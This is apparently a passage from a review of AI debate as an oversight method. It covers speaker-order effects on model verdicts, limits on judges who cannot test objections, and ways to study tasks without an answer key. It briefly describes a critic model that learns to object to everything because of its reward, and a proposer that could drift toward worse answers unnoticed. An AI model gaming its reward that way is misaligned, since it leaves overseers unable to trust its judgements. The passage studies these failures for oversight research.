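Order effects occur even without an answer key. In Carro's subjective debates, the second speaker had a large advantage in five of six pairings when the sides took turns. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), AI models assigned blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 answered at the same time, they agreed immediately in 66% of cases. When they took turns, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude went first, but only about 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 did. The models reached their own verdicts, so this result shows how order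 affects participants rather than a separate judge.

Nobody can say which speaking order led to better moral judgements, but researchers can still see that order matters. Running a debate in both orders and setting aside verdicts that change works as well for moral questions as for mathematics problems. Having both sides speak simultaneously doesn't require an answer key either.

The critic's incentive to object to everything should also carry over to tasks without an answer key, because it comes from the reward, not the subject. Developers can still monitor this by counting how often the critic concedes. Word limits may be a less suitable remedy here, because explaining how much a weakness matters often takes more words than pointing to a failing input.

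Other findings depend on the judge being able to test an objection. The theorems assume this ability, and judges of mathematics and code sometimes had it. A judge of a research plan often has no comparable test and may end up summarising the debaters' arguments, as the weaker code judges did.

The finding that a proposer can improve even while the critic wins most debates has a similar limitation. It holds only if Youden's *J* is above zero, and nobody can calculate *J* without knowing which answers are good. On a fuzzy task, *J* could fall below zero during training without anyone noticing, and the proposer would then learn to give worse answers.

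Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to study fuzzy tasks while keeping an answer key. Researchers could use questions that a specialist can judge but a non-specialist can't, and see whether debate brings the non-specialist closer to the specialist's verdict. They could also use finished research projects too recent to be in the AI models' training data. A judge would read a debate about the original plan, and the researchers would compare the verdict with what happened. With enough projects, they could measure how often good plans had the weaknesses critics complained about, which a judge needs to know to weigh an objection. Value judgements would still lack an answer key, because the outcome of a decision doesn't settle which values should have guided it.
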